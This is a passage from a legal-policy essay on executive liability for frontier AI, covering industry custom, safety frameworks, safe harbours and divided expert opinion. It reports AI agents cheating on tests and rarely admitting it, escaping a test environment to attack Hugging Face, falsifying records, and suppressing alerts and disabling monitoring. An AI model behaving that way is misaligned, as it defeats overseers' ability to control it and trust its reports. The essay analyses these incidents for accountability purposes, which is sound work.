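No developer has convinced the expert panel that it could keep much more capable AI under control. Three companies got a D or D+ for existential safety, and the other six failed. The experts acknowledged constructive attempts, such as Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring, but called them "entirely inadequate". They also doubted methods that involve reading a model's reasoning or studying its internal workings, because detecting a problem does not prevent it.

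### The same task, very different models

Gray Swan's cheating test makes models easier to compare because an outsider gives 20 of them the same tasks. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 per cent of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The news site InternetUA (2026) reports 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 from SpaceXAI, the name later reports use for xAI. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 per cent of runs. Rates vary so widely within Google alone that it is hard to speak of a normal rate for the industry.

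An executive whose model cheats in half its runs can no longer say that all models do the same. But the tracker doesn't show what is customary among developers, because it measures how models behave rather than what their developers did. Any tug company could buy a radio, but a developer can't buy whatever made Astra cheat so rarely, and may not know what it was. Astra's score shows that a low rate is achievable on this test, which is weaker evidence of another developer's negligence than a failure to buy an available precaution would be.

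The executive of the worse company can still act without knowing any rival's secrets. The company could stop its agent from deleting other people's files, require a person to approve risky actions, or warn customers about the score. These steps are inexpensive, and after the tracker's launch on 1 December 2026, the executive would struggle to explain not knowing that such steps might be needed.

Other tests have found failings that every tested model shared. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models took forbidden shortcuts in cyber tests run by the AI Security Institute (AISI). When asked afterwards, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. AISI had not prompted any model to cheat, and it treats its figures as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

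If no developer can eliminate cheating by its AI agents, a court should not expect one executive to have done so. But all developers know from the same finding that their agents may break rules under pressure, and they can choose how much access to give them. Similarly, a tug company could not have prevented a gale in 1928, and the court faulted it only for not listening to the forecast.

### How much this practice proves

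Custom is persuasive partly because many people reach it independently. The Index covers nine companies, and only three score above a D+ overall. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, researchers move between the leading companies, and all of them use similar methods to train and test models. Because these companies have learned from each other, their agreement is less persuasive than it would be if they had worked separately.

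The choice of peers also changes the answer. The middle company of the nine scores 0.88, a D-, on a scale where 2.0 is a C. An executive at Anthropic who did only what the average developer does would be doing far less than Anthropic does now. The reasonable-steps test compares people in the same circumstances, which should mean executives at companies whose models have similar capabilities. A developer with a much weaker model could defend doing less. The developer of the most capable model might have only two or three peers, or none on the day it releases the model.

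Competition makes it harder to interpret common industry practice as a judgement about safety. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They also called for government support for a global effort to slow the automation of AI development. When they say publicly that competition keeps them from being more careful, their conduct is poor evidence of how much care they think is enough.

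AI companies also don't disclose much of what they do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, and that transparency fell in 2025 after improving the year before. An executive cannot get fair warning from a custom that rivals keep secret. A court could order the company being sued to hand over its records, but would find it harder to learn what the company's competitors do. Those competitors would have little reason to volunteer evidence that they were careless too.

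### If a rival drops its safeguards

Some developers' safety frameworks have taken competitors' conduct into account. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar exception, on the grounds that its own model would then add little risk.

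Both companies have since revised their policies, and a court would look at the wording in force when the executive made the decision. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain danger lines. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

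The reasoning behind these exceptions is partly sound. Suppose the safeguards on two equally capable models keep the yearly chance of a $50 billion cyberattack at 1 per cent. If either company dropped its safeguards, the chance would rise to 2 per cent, because criminals would use the unprotected model. If the other company then dropped its own, the chance might rise only to 2.2 per cent. A company's safeguards therefore prevent $500 million in expected harm a year if its rival keeps its safeguards, but only $100 million if its rival drops them. Even then, the Hand formula requires the company to keep its safeguards if they cost $20 million a year.

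A rival's carelessness therefore reduces the value of a safeguard without necessarily making it worthless, so an executive who relied on such a clause would need to estimate how much value remained. The argument also assumes that a criminal could use the rival's model instead. It fails if the rival's model is less capable, and it does not apply to dangers from a company's own agents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a less secure test environment at another developer would not have reduced the harm.

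If courts treated custom as a complete defence, these clauses would be dangerous. The least careful developer could drop a safeguard, the next could follow because the safeguard had lost most of its value, and each later company could cite more examples. Once they had all done so, every executive would be complying with custom. OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective than the rival would slow this process, but only for a company that kept the condition.

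### When companies try to slow down together

An executive who wants to delay a model may fear losing customers to rivals, but agreeing with those rivals that everyone will delay is risky under American antitrust law, which protects competition. On 18 September 2026 four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development, making paid subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports the claim that most of the coordination happened in public on one day, 12 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that day calling for industry-wide cooperation on slowing down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in agreement.

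Amodei had foreseen the problem and suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or legislation. According to Huamani, Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies. The case, *Buist v Anthropic*, is at an early stage, and no court had certified a class of subscribers by 3 October (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

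The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, and four executives who publicly share an opinion have not necessarily made one. But if the executives did agree to slow down, their good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because low prices might lead to unsafe buildings. It held that a defendant cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Companies could defend a shared testing method much more easily than a shared release date, because each company would still decide when to release.

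The suit weakens the inference from custom, in the law of reasonable steps, that delay is unnecessary if no developer delays its models for safety. Each company may have wanted a delay that it could not sustain alone and could not lawfully arrange with the others.

It does not excuse an executive who releases a dangerous model, though, because the subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Companies sometimes stop alone. Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. An executive who delays a release can reduce the antitrust risk by deciding independently and recording reasons that concern the company's own model, instead of relying on an understanding that rivals will wait too.

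Practices can also spread without an agreement if a developer publishes how it tests its models and competitors copy the method. According to InternetUA, one purpose of Gray Swan's tracker is to help developers arrive at shared safety standards. Publication would also make industry custom more useful as evidence, because executives and judges could see what other companies do.

### Custom as a floor, but not a ceiling

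Matching other developers should not be enough to protect an executive who has a specific reason to do more. If a company's own test shows that its model hides what it is doing, it is irrelevant that rivals released their models after running the same test, because those models may have passed. Each company knows things about its own models that nobody else does, so industry custom cannot limit what its executives are required to do. The rule in *Stokes* for better-informed employers supports this conclusion.

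Industry practice works better as a minimum. The leading developers test for biological and cyber capabilities before a major release, bring in outside testers and publish much of what they find. An executive at a comparable company who skipped all of this would struggle to argue that a competent person would have done the same. Hand said something similar about the tug companies without radios. An executive should still be able to justify an exception, for example by using a better test or showing that the model is too weak to need one. And a precaution should not become compulsory as soon as one company tries it, or nobody would want to be first. The radio had more in its favour than one tug line's example, because it was cheap, it worked, and the tows that received the forecast had acted on it.

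Industry practice can also get worse. Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in December 2025, four received a lower grade in summer 2026 and only Meta received a higher one. Some of that may reflect stricter grading. But if developers do abandon a precaution together, a court can still ask why. A company has a good answer if it dropped a test because of false alarms, but a poor one if it did so because its rivals had, since its earlier practice shows that it was able to take the precaution and once thought it worthwhile.

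## Does following a published framework protect an executive?

Developers keep much of their practice secret, but anyone can read a published framework and compare an executive's decision with it. How much following one protects an executive depends mainly on who wrote it, how much it leaves to the company's judgement, and whether a statute or regulator gives it legal weight. No law yet gives AI executives general protection for following a published framework.

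### Who wrote the rules

Developers wrote some of the frameworks themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

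Standards bodies have published others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, followed that December. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models.

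| Framework | What it requires on testing | Who decides that the risk is acceptable | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A report every three to six months, and an extra analysis for a significantly more capable model | The chief executive and a designated safety officer | Outside reviewers in some cases; a yearly outside check of procedure |
| OpenAI | Tests for biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Mainly the company |
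| Google DeepMind | Tests for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment | An internal governance body | Mainly the company |
| NIST | Measurement of risks by methods the company chooses | The company | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk and impact assessments within a managed process | The company, using its own criteria | Certification auditors, if the company wants a certificate |
| EU code | Evaluations of listed systemic risks, usually with outside testers | The company, using risk tiers it set beforehand | The European AI Office |

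In every row, the company decides how much risk to accept. NIST expressly declines to set a tolerance, although it advises companies to stop developing and deploying an AI system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks. An ISO certificate shows that a company has a process for finding and treating risks, but the certifier does not test whether a model could help somebody make a weapon. Following either standard would help an executive accused of having no process for managing risk, but not one accused of using that process to reach a bad decision.

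### What the developers' policies have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies. All 12 include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities when testing it.

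The last figure matters most to an executive who relies on a clean test result, because poor elicitation is the simplest cause of a false negative. A company whose policy lacks that commitment can follow the policy and still test its model badly.

METR recorded whether an element was present, not how firmly the company had committed to it. For example, xAI counts as having thresholds, although its policy describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". METR also made the comparison before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

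Thresholds differ between companies. For biological weapons, OpenAI defines its "High" level by comparing the help a novice gets from the model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic considers whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education. Google DeepMind refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale". The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and not another's, so an executive cannot defend a release by citing an industry threshold.

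The policies are also vague about how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. A blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards barely mention a level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair, because an executive could claim to have met the requirement whether the company's test catches 95 per cent of failures or 30 per cent.

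Anthropic more openly admits that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it relies instead on written arguments about risk. That may be the best anyone can do with immature tests, but it makes the policy hard to violate, because an executive can nearly always produce an argument.

Outside review partly makes up for this. Anthropic must obtain a review when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research to a specified degree. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic asks it to comment publicly within 30 days. But the reviewer receives the report at about the same time as the board, so its criticism may arrive after the executives have decided. The yearly outside check covers whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

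Some outside checks have gone beyond reading reports. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. An executive who commissions that kind of test and fixes the problems found has better evidence of reasonable steps than one who can show only that the company followed its policy.

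### When the law makes a company keep its promises

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine these companies from 2 August 2026, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way.

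The code demands more than the NIST framework because it makes companies commit in advance. For each systemic risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. This stops a company from waiting for the results and then setting a limit just above them. The code also requires a safety margin that allows for the limitations of the evaluations, so a signatory cannot treat a favorable result as exact.

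California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

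These laws bind companies, not individual executives, but a court judging an executive could still use them by analogy as evidence of the minimum legislators expect. That minimum is for a company to set thresholds, test against them, and do what it said it would. California lets companies choose their own thresholds, which gives them an incentive to promise little.

Companies can also separate their voluntary commitments from those the law enforces. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match California's law and the EU code. It kept its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic likewise handles California's requirements in documents separate from its voluntary policy. A company that breaks its voluntary policy may therefore not break state law, although a claimant could still use the policy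 as evidence of what the company thought necessary.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's preferred term for AI in general). The six signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Their commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

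Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 and board reviews also due in January. Auditors could therefore start work a month before they have a common standard to apply. Until the standards arrive, they can check whether a company follows its own policy but have no agreed basis for judging whether the policy is good enough.

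Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Outside auditors would reduce this self-policing, provided that they can see the important evidence and the company cannot simply replace them when they criticise it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the Accord binding.

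The Accord currently gives an executive no legal defence. Its most important effect on personal liability may come from the auditors' written findings, because an executive who is told that the company's tests are unreliable has notice of the problem. Tony Gibson's board had such notice when it read that the port's safety figures were probably wrong. An executive who hires an auditor and ignores the findings could be in a worse position than before the audit.

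### Breaking a framework

According to Boone, California alleges in its suit over the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. On that theory, a company does wrong when its conduct doesn't match what it told the public, so a company that had promised less would have been harder to sue.

In a reasonable-steps case, the broken promise would instead be evidence that the company had recognised the danger. An executive who skipped a test the policy required would then need a good explanation.

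An executive may have a good reason to depart from a published framework. The FCA considers whether a manager took reasonable steps to follow the firm's procedures, "where this was itself appropriate". If a required test no longer works because new models recognise it, replacing it with a better one is probably more careful than running it again. The executive should record the reason at the time. Anthropic, for example, undertakes to track and report any noteworthy departure from the safeguards it described in a risk report.

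### Weakening a framework

A company can avoid breaking its own rules by changing them first. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026.

The company argued that pausing alone would let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and might make the world less safe. Its current policy commits it to delay as needed when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In other circumstances, it would "strongly consider" pausing. If it wants to proceed mainly because rivals' models already pose similar dangers, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve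 the risk report.

Anthropic may be right that one developer pausing alone would do little for the world, but this would be an awkward defence for an executive whose own model had caused the harm, because a reasonable-steps duty concerns what the executive did about the activity they ran. The approval rule is useful because it requires an executive to persuade other people of the argument before relying on it.

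A court would probably want to know why and when the company changed its framework. Revising it after months of discussion and better evidence is ordinary maintenance, but revising it the week after a model failed the old test looks like an excuse. Anthropic sensibly says it will try not to make its public safety goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them".

A company can also weaken a framework by removing the people who carry it out, even if the text stays the same. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Whichever account is right, an executive responsible for a policy would have to make sure that somebody had the time and authority to apply it.

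### Following a framework that misses the danger

Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs strong safeguards before deployment and appropriate security controls during development. Only a model rated Critical needs safeguards against the associated risks throughout development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The strictest requirements therefore depend on OpenAI recognising how capable the model is.

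OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped and attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. When a framework prescribes safeguards according to test results and a test misses a capability, a company can follow every rule and still leave out the safeguard it needed.

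OpenAI's response partly solves this problem. The company now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20 per cent to the computing required. Because the rule uses an existing model as the cutoff, nobody has to predict that a new model is dangerous before turning on the monitor. But someone still has to check that the monitor works. Boone reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI announced in October that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

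The framework has also worked as intended. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 1 September the company concluded that Astra had reached that level, which required stronger safeguards (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). An executive could cite this as evidence that the framework was more than publicity, since it affected a valuable product.

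A framework can also leave out a danger. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation, and so does the document OpenAI published in 2026 to match its legal obligations.

Suppose an executive learns from a test that a new model is unusually good at manipulating voters, and releases it without further precautions because the company's main policy does not mention manipulation. The policy would be a poor defence, because the executive knew of the danger and other frameworks covered it. In *Baker*, average employers could rely on a noise code that left some workers at risk, but the government had written that code. An executive cannot expect the same deference for an omission the company chose itself.

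### How much weight the law can give a code

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has committed not to take action against anyone for behaviour it considers in line with its own guidance, or with industry guidance it has confirmed, as that guidance stood at the time. The commitment also covers cases under the duty of responsibility. The protection is strong, but the FCA decides whether the behaviour was in line with the guidance.

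The FCA gives less weight to the market codes it recognises for activities it does not regulate, such as the FX Global Code for currency trading. Following one "will tend to indicate compliance" with rules on proper standards of market conduct, and the FCA will usually not act against someone who does so.

Guidance on money laundering carries even less weight. It comes from the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group, which represents financial trade associations. When the FCA decides whether to penalise a firm for poor controls against money laundering, it considers whether the firm followed that guidance. The Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 applies a similar rule to individuals. If someone in a regulated business is charged with failing to report suspected money laundering, the court must consider whether they followed relevant guidance approved by the Treasury, but it can still convict them if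 they did.

The table compares these rules with some from other fields.

| Legal weight | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant evidence | UK money-laundering guidance | The court or regulator considers whether the person followed it |
| Indication of compliance | Market codes the FCA recognises | Following the code usually prevents action |
| Burden on those who depart from it | Approved codes under Britain's workplace-safety law | A defendant who did not follow the code must show that it complied another way |
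| Presumption of compliance | Harmonised standards under the EU's AI Act | A company that meets the standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers |
| Complete defence | Ohio's cybersecurity law | A company that proves it followed a listed framework defeats certain claims |

The bottom row is a full safe harbour, where complying with the code is enough to avoid liability. Ohio created one in 2018 for companies that suffer a data breach. A company has a defence to negligence-type claims if its written security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. Connecticut's 2021 law offers less protection. Complying companies are protected from punitive damages but can still be ordered to compensate victims.

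States have begun to use the same approach for AI. A Texas law in force since January 2026 bans certain uses of AI, such as systems designed to encourage people to harm themselves. A defendant can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, contained a comparable defence for companies that found and cured violations, but the Act addressed discrimination and the legislature later postponed it.

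A 2025 California bill, SB 813, came closer to addressing catastrophic risk. As introduced, it would have let private bodies approved by the Attorney General certify AI models, and given the developers of certified models a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

### The case for a safe harbour

The main attraction of a code with a safe harbour is the certainty it would give executives. The reasonable-steps test offers them little guidance when few people have done the job and experts disagree about the danger. The code would specify which tests to run and what to do with the results.

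A safe harbour also rewards companies for adopting a code. A developer that currently does little testing may decide that legal protection justifies the expense of following one, so a legislature can improve safety without forcing every company to take part. Companies may also be more willing to look for problems if finding one and dealing with it as the code requires does not expose them to liability.

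### The case against one

A safe harbour encourages careless companies to do more, but it may also encourage careful ones to do less. Suppose each of ten developers has a 2 per cent yearly chance of causing a disaster if it ignores the code, 1 per cent if it follows the code, and 0.5 per cent if it goes further. Without a safe harbour, four go further and six ignore the code, so the expected number of disasters is 0.14 a year. If a safe harbour leads all ten to do exactly what the code requires, the number falls to 0.10.

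But if seven developers would have gone further anyway, the number without the safe harbour is only 0.095, and introducing the safe harbour makes things slightly worse. The example treats every developer as equally dangerous, but the most careful companies may also have the most capable models. Discouraging their extra precautions would then do more damage than in the example.

Codes also go out of date. The FCA recognises market codes for about three years at a time, which may suit currency trading, but tests of AI models can become too easy within months. If a code written in April 2026 had relied on the AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network, an executive following it in December would have been using a test that no longer distinguished between the leading models.

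Companies may have too much influence over the codes meant to restrain them. GovAI points out that developers' own frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. This was partly unavoidable because the developers had most of the relevant expertise. Their influence matters less when a code is only evidence, since a court can give a weak code little weight, but under a full safe harbour the court would have to accept even a weak code.

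Box-ticking is probably the most serious objection. A code can require a company to run a test much more easily than it can require somebody to think carefully about the result. Carlos Abarca had plenty of paperwork at TSB, and a safe harbour based on documents could have protected him.

### Conditions that might help

Some existing laws partly address the problem of outdated frameworks. Ohio requires companies to conform to a revised framework within a year of its publication. A year is too long for AI, but the principle is sound. A code could expire after six months unless an independent body renewed it. Anthropic already publishes risk reports every three to six months, so a similar review cycle seems realistic. SB 813 proposed letting the Attorney General withdraw approval from a certifying body if changes in technology had made the body's methods obsolete.

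Short expiry dates would leave an executive planning a long training run unsure which rules would apply at the end of it. A legislature could reduce this problem by providing that an expired code loses its full protection but still counts as evidence. An executive who had followed the code in good faith could then cite it in their defence, and a court could consider whether newer knowledge had made it inadequate.

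Under Utah's cybersecurity law, a company loses the defence if it had actual notice of a threat, did not take known remedial steps within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. An AI safe harbour with a similar exception would not protect an executive who released a model after learning that it could recognise and cheat the required tests. The exception should also cover warnings that the executive would have received if the company's reporting had worked. Otherwise, executives would have a reason to keep bad news from reaching them.

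The defence could discourage box-ticking by requiring an outside auditor to confirm that the tests were genuine and that the company had acted on the results. The auditor would need access to the unredacted evidence and should not depend on the company for most of its income. Preventing industry from shaping the framework to suit itself is harder, but the money-laundering guidance offers a reasonable model, in which industry writes the draft and a public authority decides whether to approve it.

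A legislature could also protect the executive without protecting the company. An executive who had followed a current, approved code and had no warning of its failings would not face personal penalties, but people harmed by the model could still claim compensation from the company. The executive would know in advance how to avoid a personal penalty, as anyone facing one should, and the company would still have a financial reason to do more than the code requires.

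Even with these conditions, a full safe harbour seems premature for catastrophic risks. Nobody can yet write a code whose tests reliably exclude such risks, so the law would treat compliance as enough before anyone knew whether it was. The approach to money-laundering guidance suits the present evidence better, because an executive would get credit for following a good code but would still have to respond to a danger it missed.

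## What should an executive do when the experts disagree?

An executive who finds no clear answer in industry practice or a published framework will probably turn to experts. Expert opinion is a difficult standard to judge conduct against, because competent people who have read the same evidence give opposite advice. English courts have long had a rule for doctors when medical experts disagree, but no court has applied it to the release of an AI model, and the rule depends on features of medicine that AI lacks.

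### What the experts agree on

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest statement of common ground, drawing on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It treats as established that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. It also reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. According to the report, testing before release has become less reliable, and several layers of safeguards work better than one. An executive who assumed the opposite of any of these findings would need unusually good evidence.

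Experts disagree, however, about "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some think this implausible, while others think it likely enough to need attention now. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people's wishes, and how much access people will give them. Researchers lack detailed accounts of how control could be lost. They also do not know at what level of ability precautions should become mandatory, or how well the behaviour of today's models predicts that of more capable ones.

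The report draws on evidence published before December 2025, and its description of AI agents as failing on longer tasks is already out of date. The United Nations' 40-member scientific panel on AI devoted its first brief to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. *Traditional Safety Measures are 'Unraveling' as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* (Wright, 2026) reports the panel's view that any safeguards the industry adopts today will soon be obsolete.

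An executive should not count the report and the brief as two independent opinions, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the group behind one and co-chairs the group behind the other. The report does reflect more than the worried side's view, though, since its senior advisers include Thomas Dietterich and Arvind Narayanan, who both doubt the more extreme claims about AI.

### How far apart the estimates are

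The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks specialists for forecasts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarised answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at think tanks. The panel also includes "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records.

In a later round, in May and June 2026, experts answered questions about a catastrophe caused directly by AI that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

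| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Much of the disagreement about danger may therefore be about speed. Experts and superforecasters both thought a smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, was more likely than not by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 70 per cent.

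A median forecast doesn't show how unsure each expert is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Their median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Less than a year later, in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) listed breakthroughs that included an OpenAI result on the Navier-Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems. The panel may have underestimated the speed of progress, and its estimates of danger depend heavily on that speed.

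*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the experts rated 18 of 24 risks as more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. The experts put only five risks above 10 per cent if cost-effective, reasonable precautions were taken. They specialise in AI risk, so they may worry more than other researchers. But the fall from 18 to five weakens an executive's claim that nothing useful could have been done.

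The wording of a survey also matters. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, half of the respondents gave at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed that AI threatens humanity's existence. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to a different criticism, that only a handful of people saw the extinction questions. It points out that nearly all respondents saw them, but this does not account for researchers who, like Dietterich, never responded.

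Discussion may not bring the two sides together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI risk to debate it at length. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent, and neither moved much towards the other. An executive is therefore unlikely to resolve the disagreement in the week before a launch.

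### The case for doubt

Perhaps the fullest sceptical argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also helped write the international report. They expect AI to transform society slowly, as electricity did, because people and organisations take years to adapt to a new tool. They think the danger depends less on how intelligent a system is than on how much power people give it. Companies already know how to limit that power by restricting a system's access, monitoring it and keeping a way to shut it off. Elsewhere they have argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from.

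Many security specialists take a similar line. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that they argue the incidents on record call for tighter oversight, not panic. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports both sides. Exposed login details and weak isolation are ordinary security faults with ordinary remedies, but the agents looked for those faults themselves, and some falsified records.

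An executive can take many precautions without deciding who is right about extinction. Sceptics and worried experts both want companies to restrict what AI agents can access and to monitor what they do. An executive who omitted these precautions would have almost no informed opinion to support that choice.

### How the law treats divided medical opinion

In 1954 John Bolam received electroconvulsive therapy for depression at a London hospital. The doctor did not give him a muscle relaxant or restrain him, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Doctors disagreed about both precautions, partly because relaxants carried a small risk of death. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, even if another body disagrees. The jury found for the hospital.

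*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added a condition. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing difficulties, and a doctor did not come when a nurse called. He suffered brain damage and later died. The doctor said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, so the court had to decide whether leaving it out would have been negligent. Five experts thought any competent doctor would have inserted the tube, and three disagreed.

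Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that expert opinion protects a doctor only if it has a logical basis. When the issue is whether to take a risk, the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. He expected judges to reject a competent expert's opinion only rarely. Patrick's family lost because inserting the tube carried its own risks.

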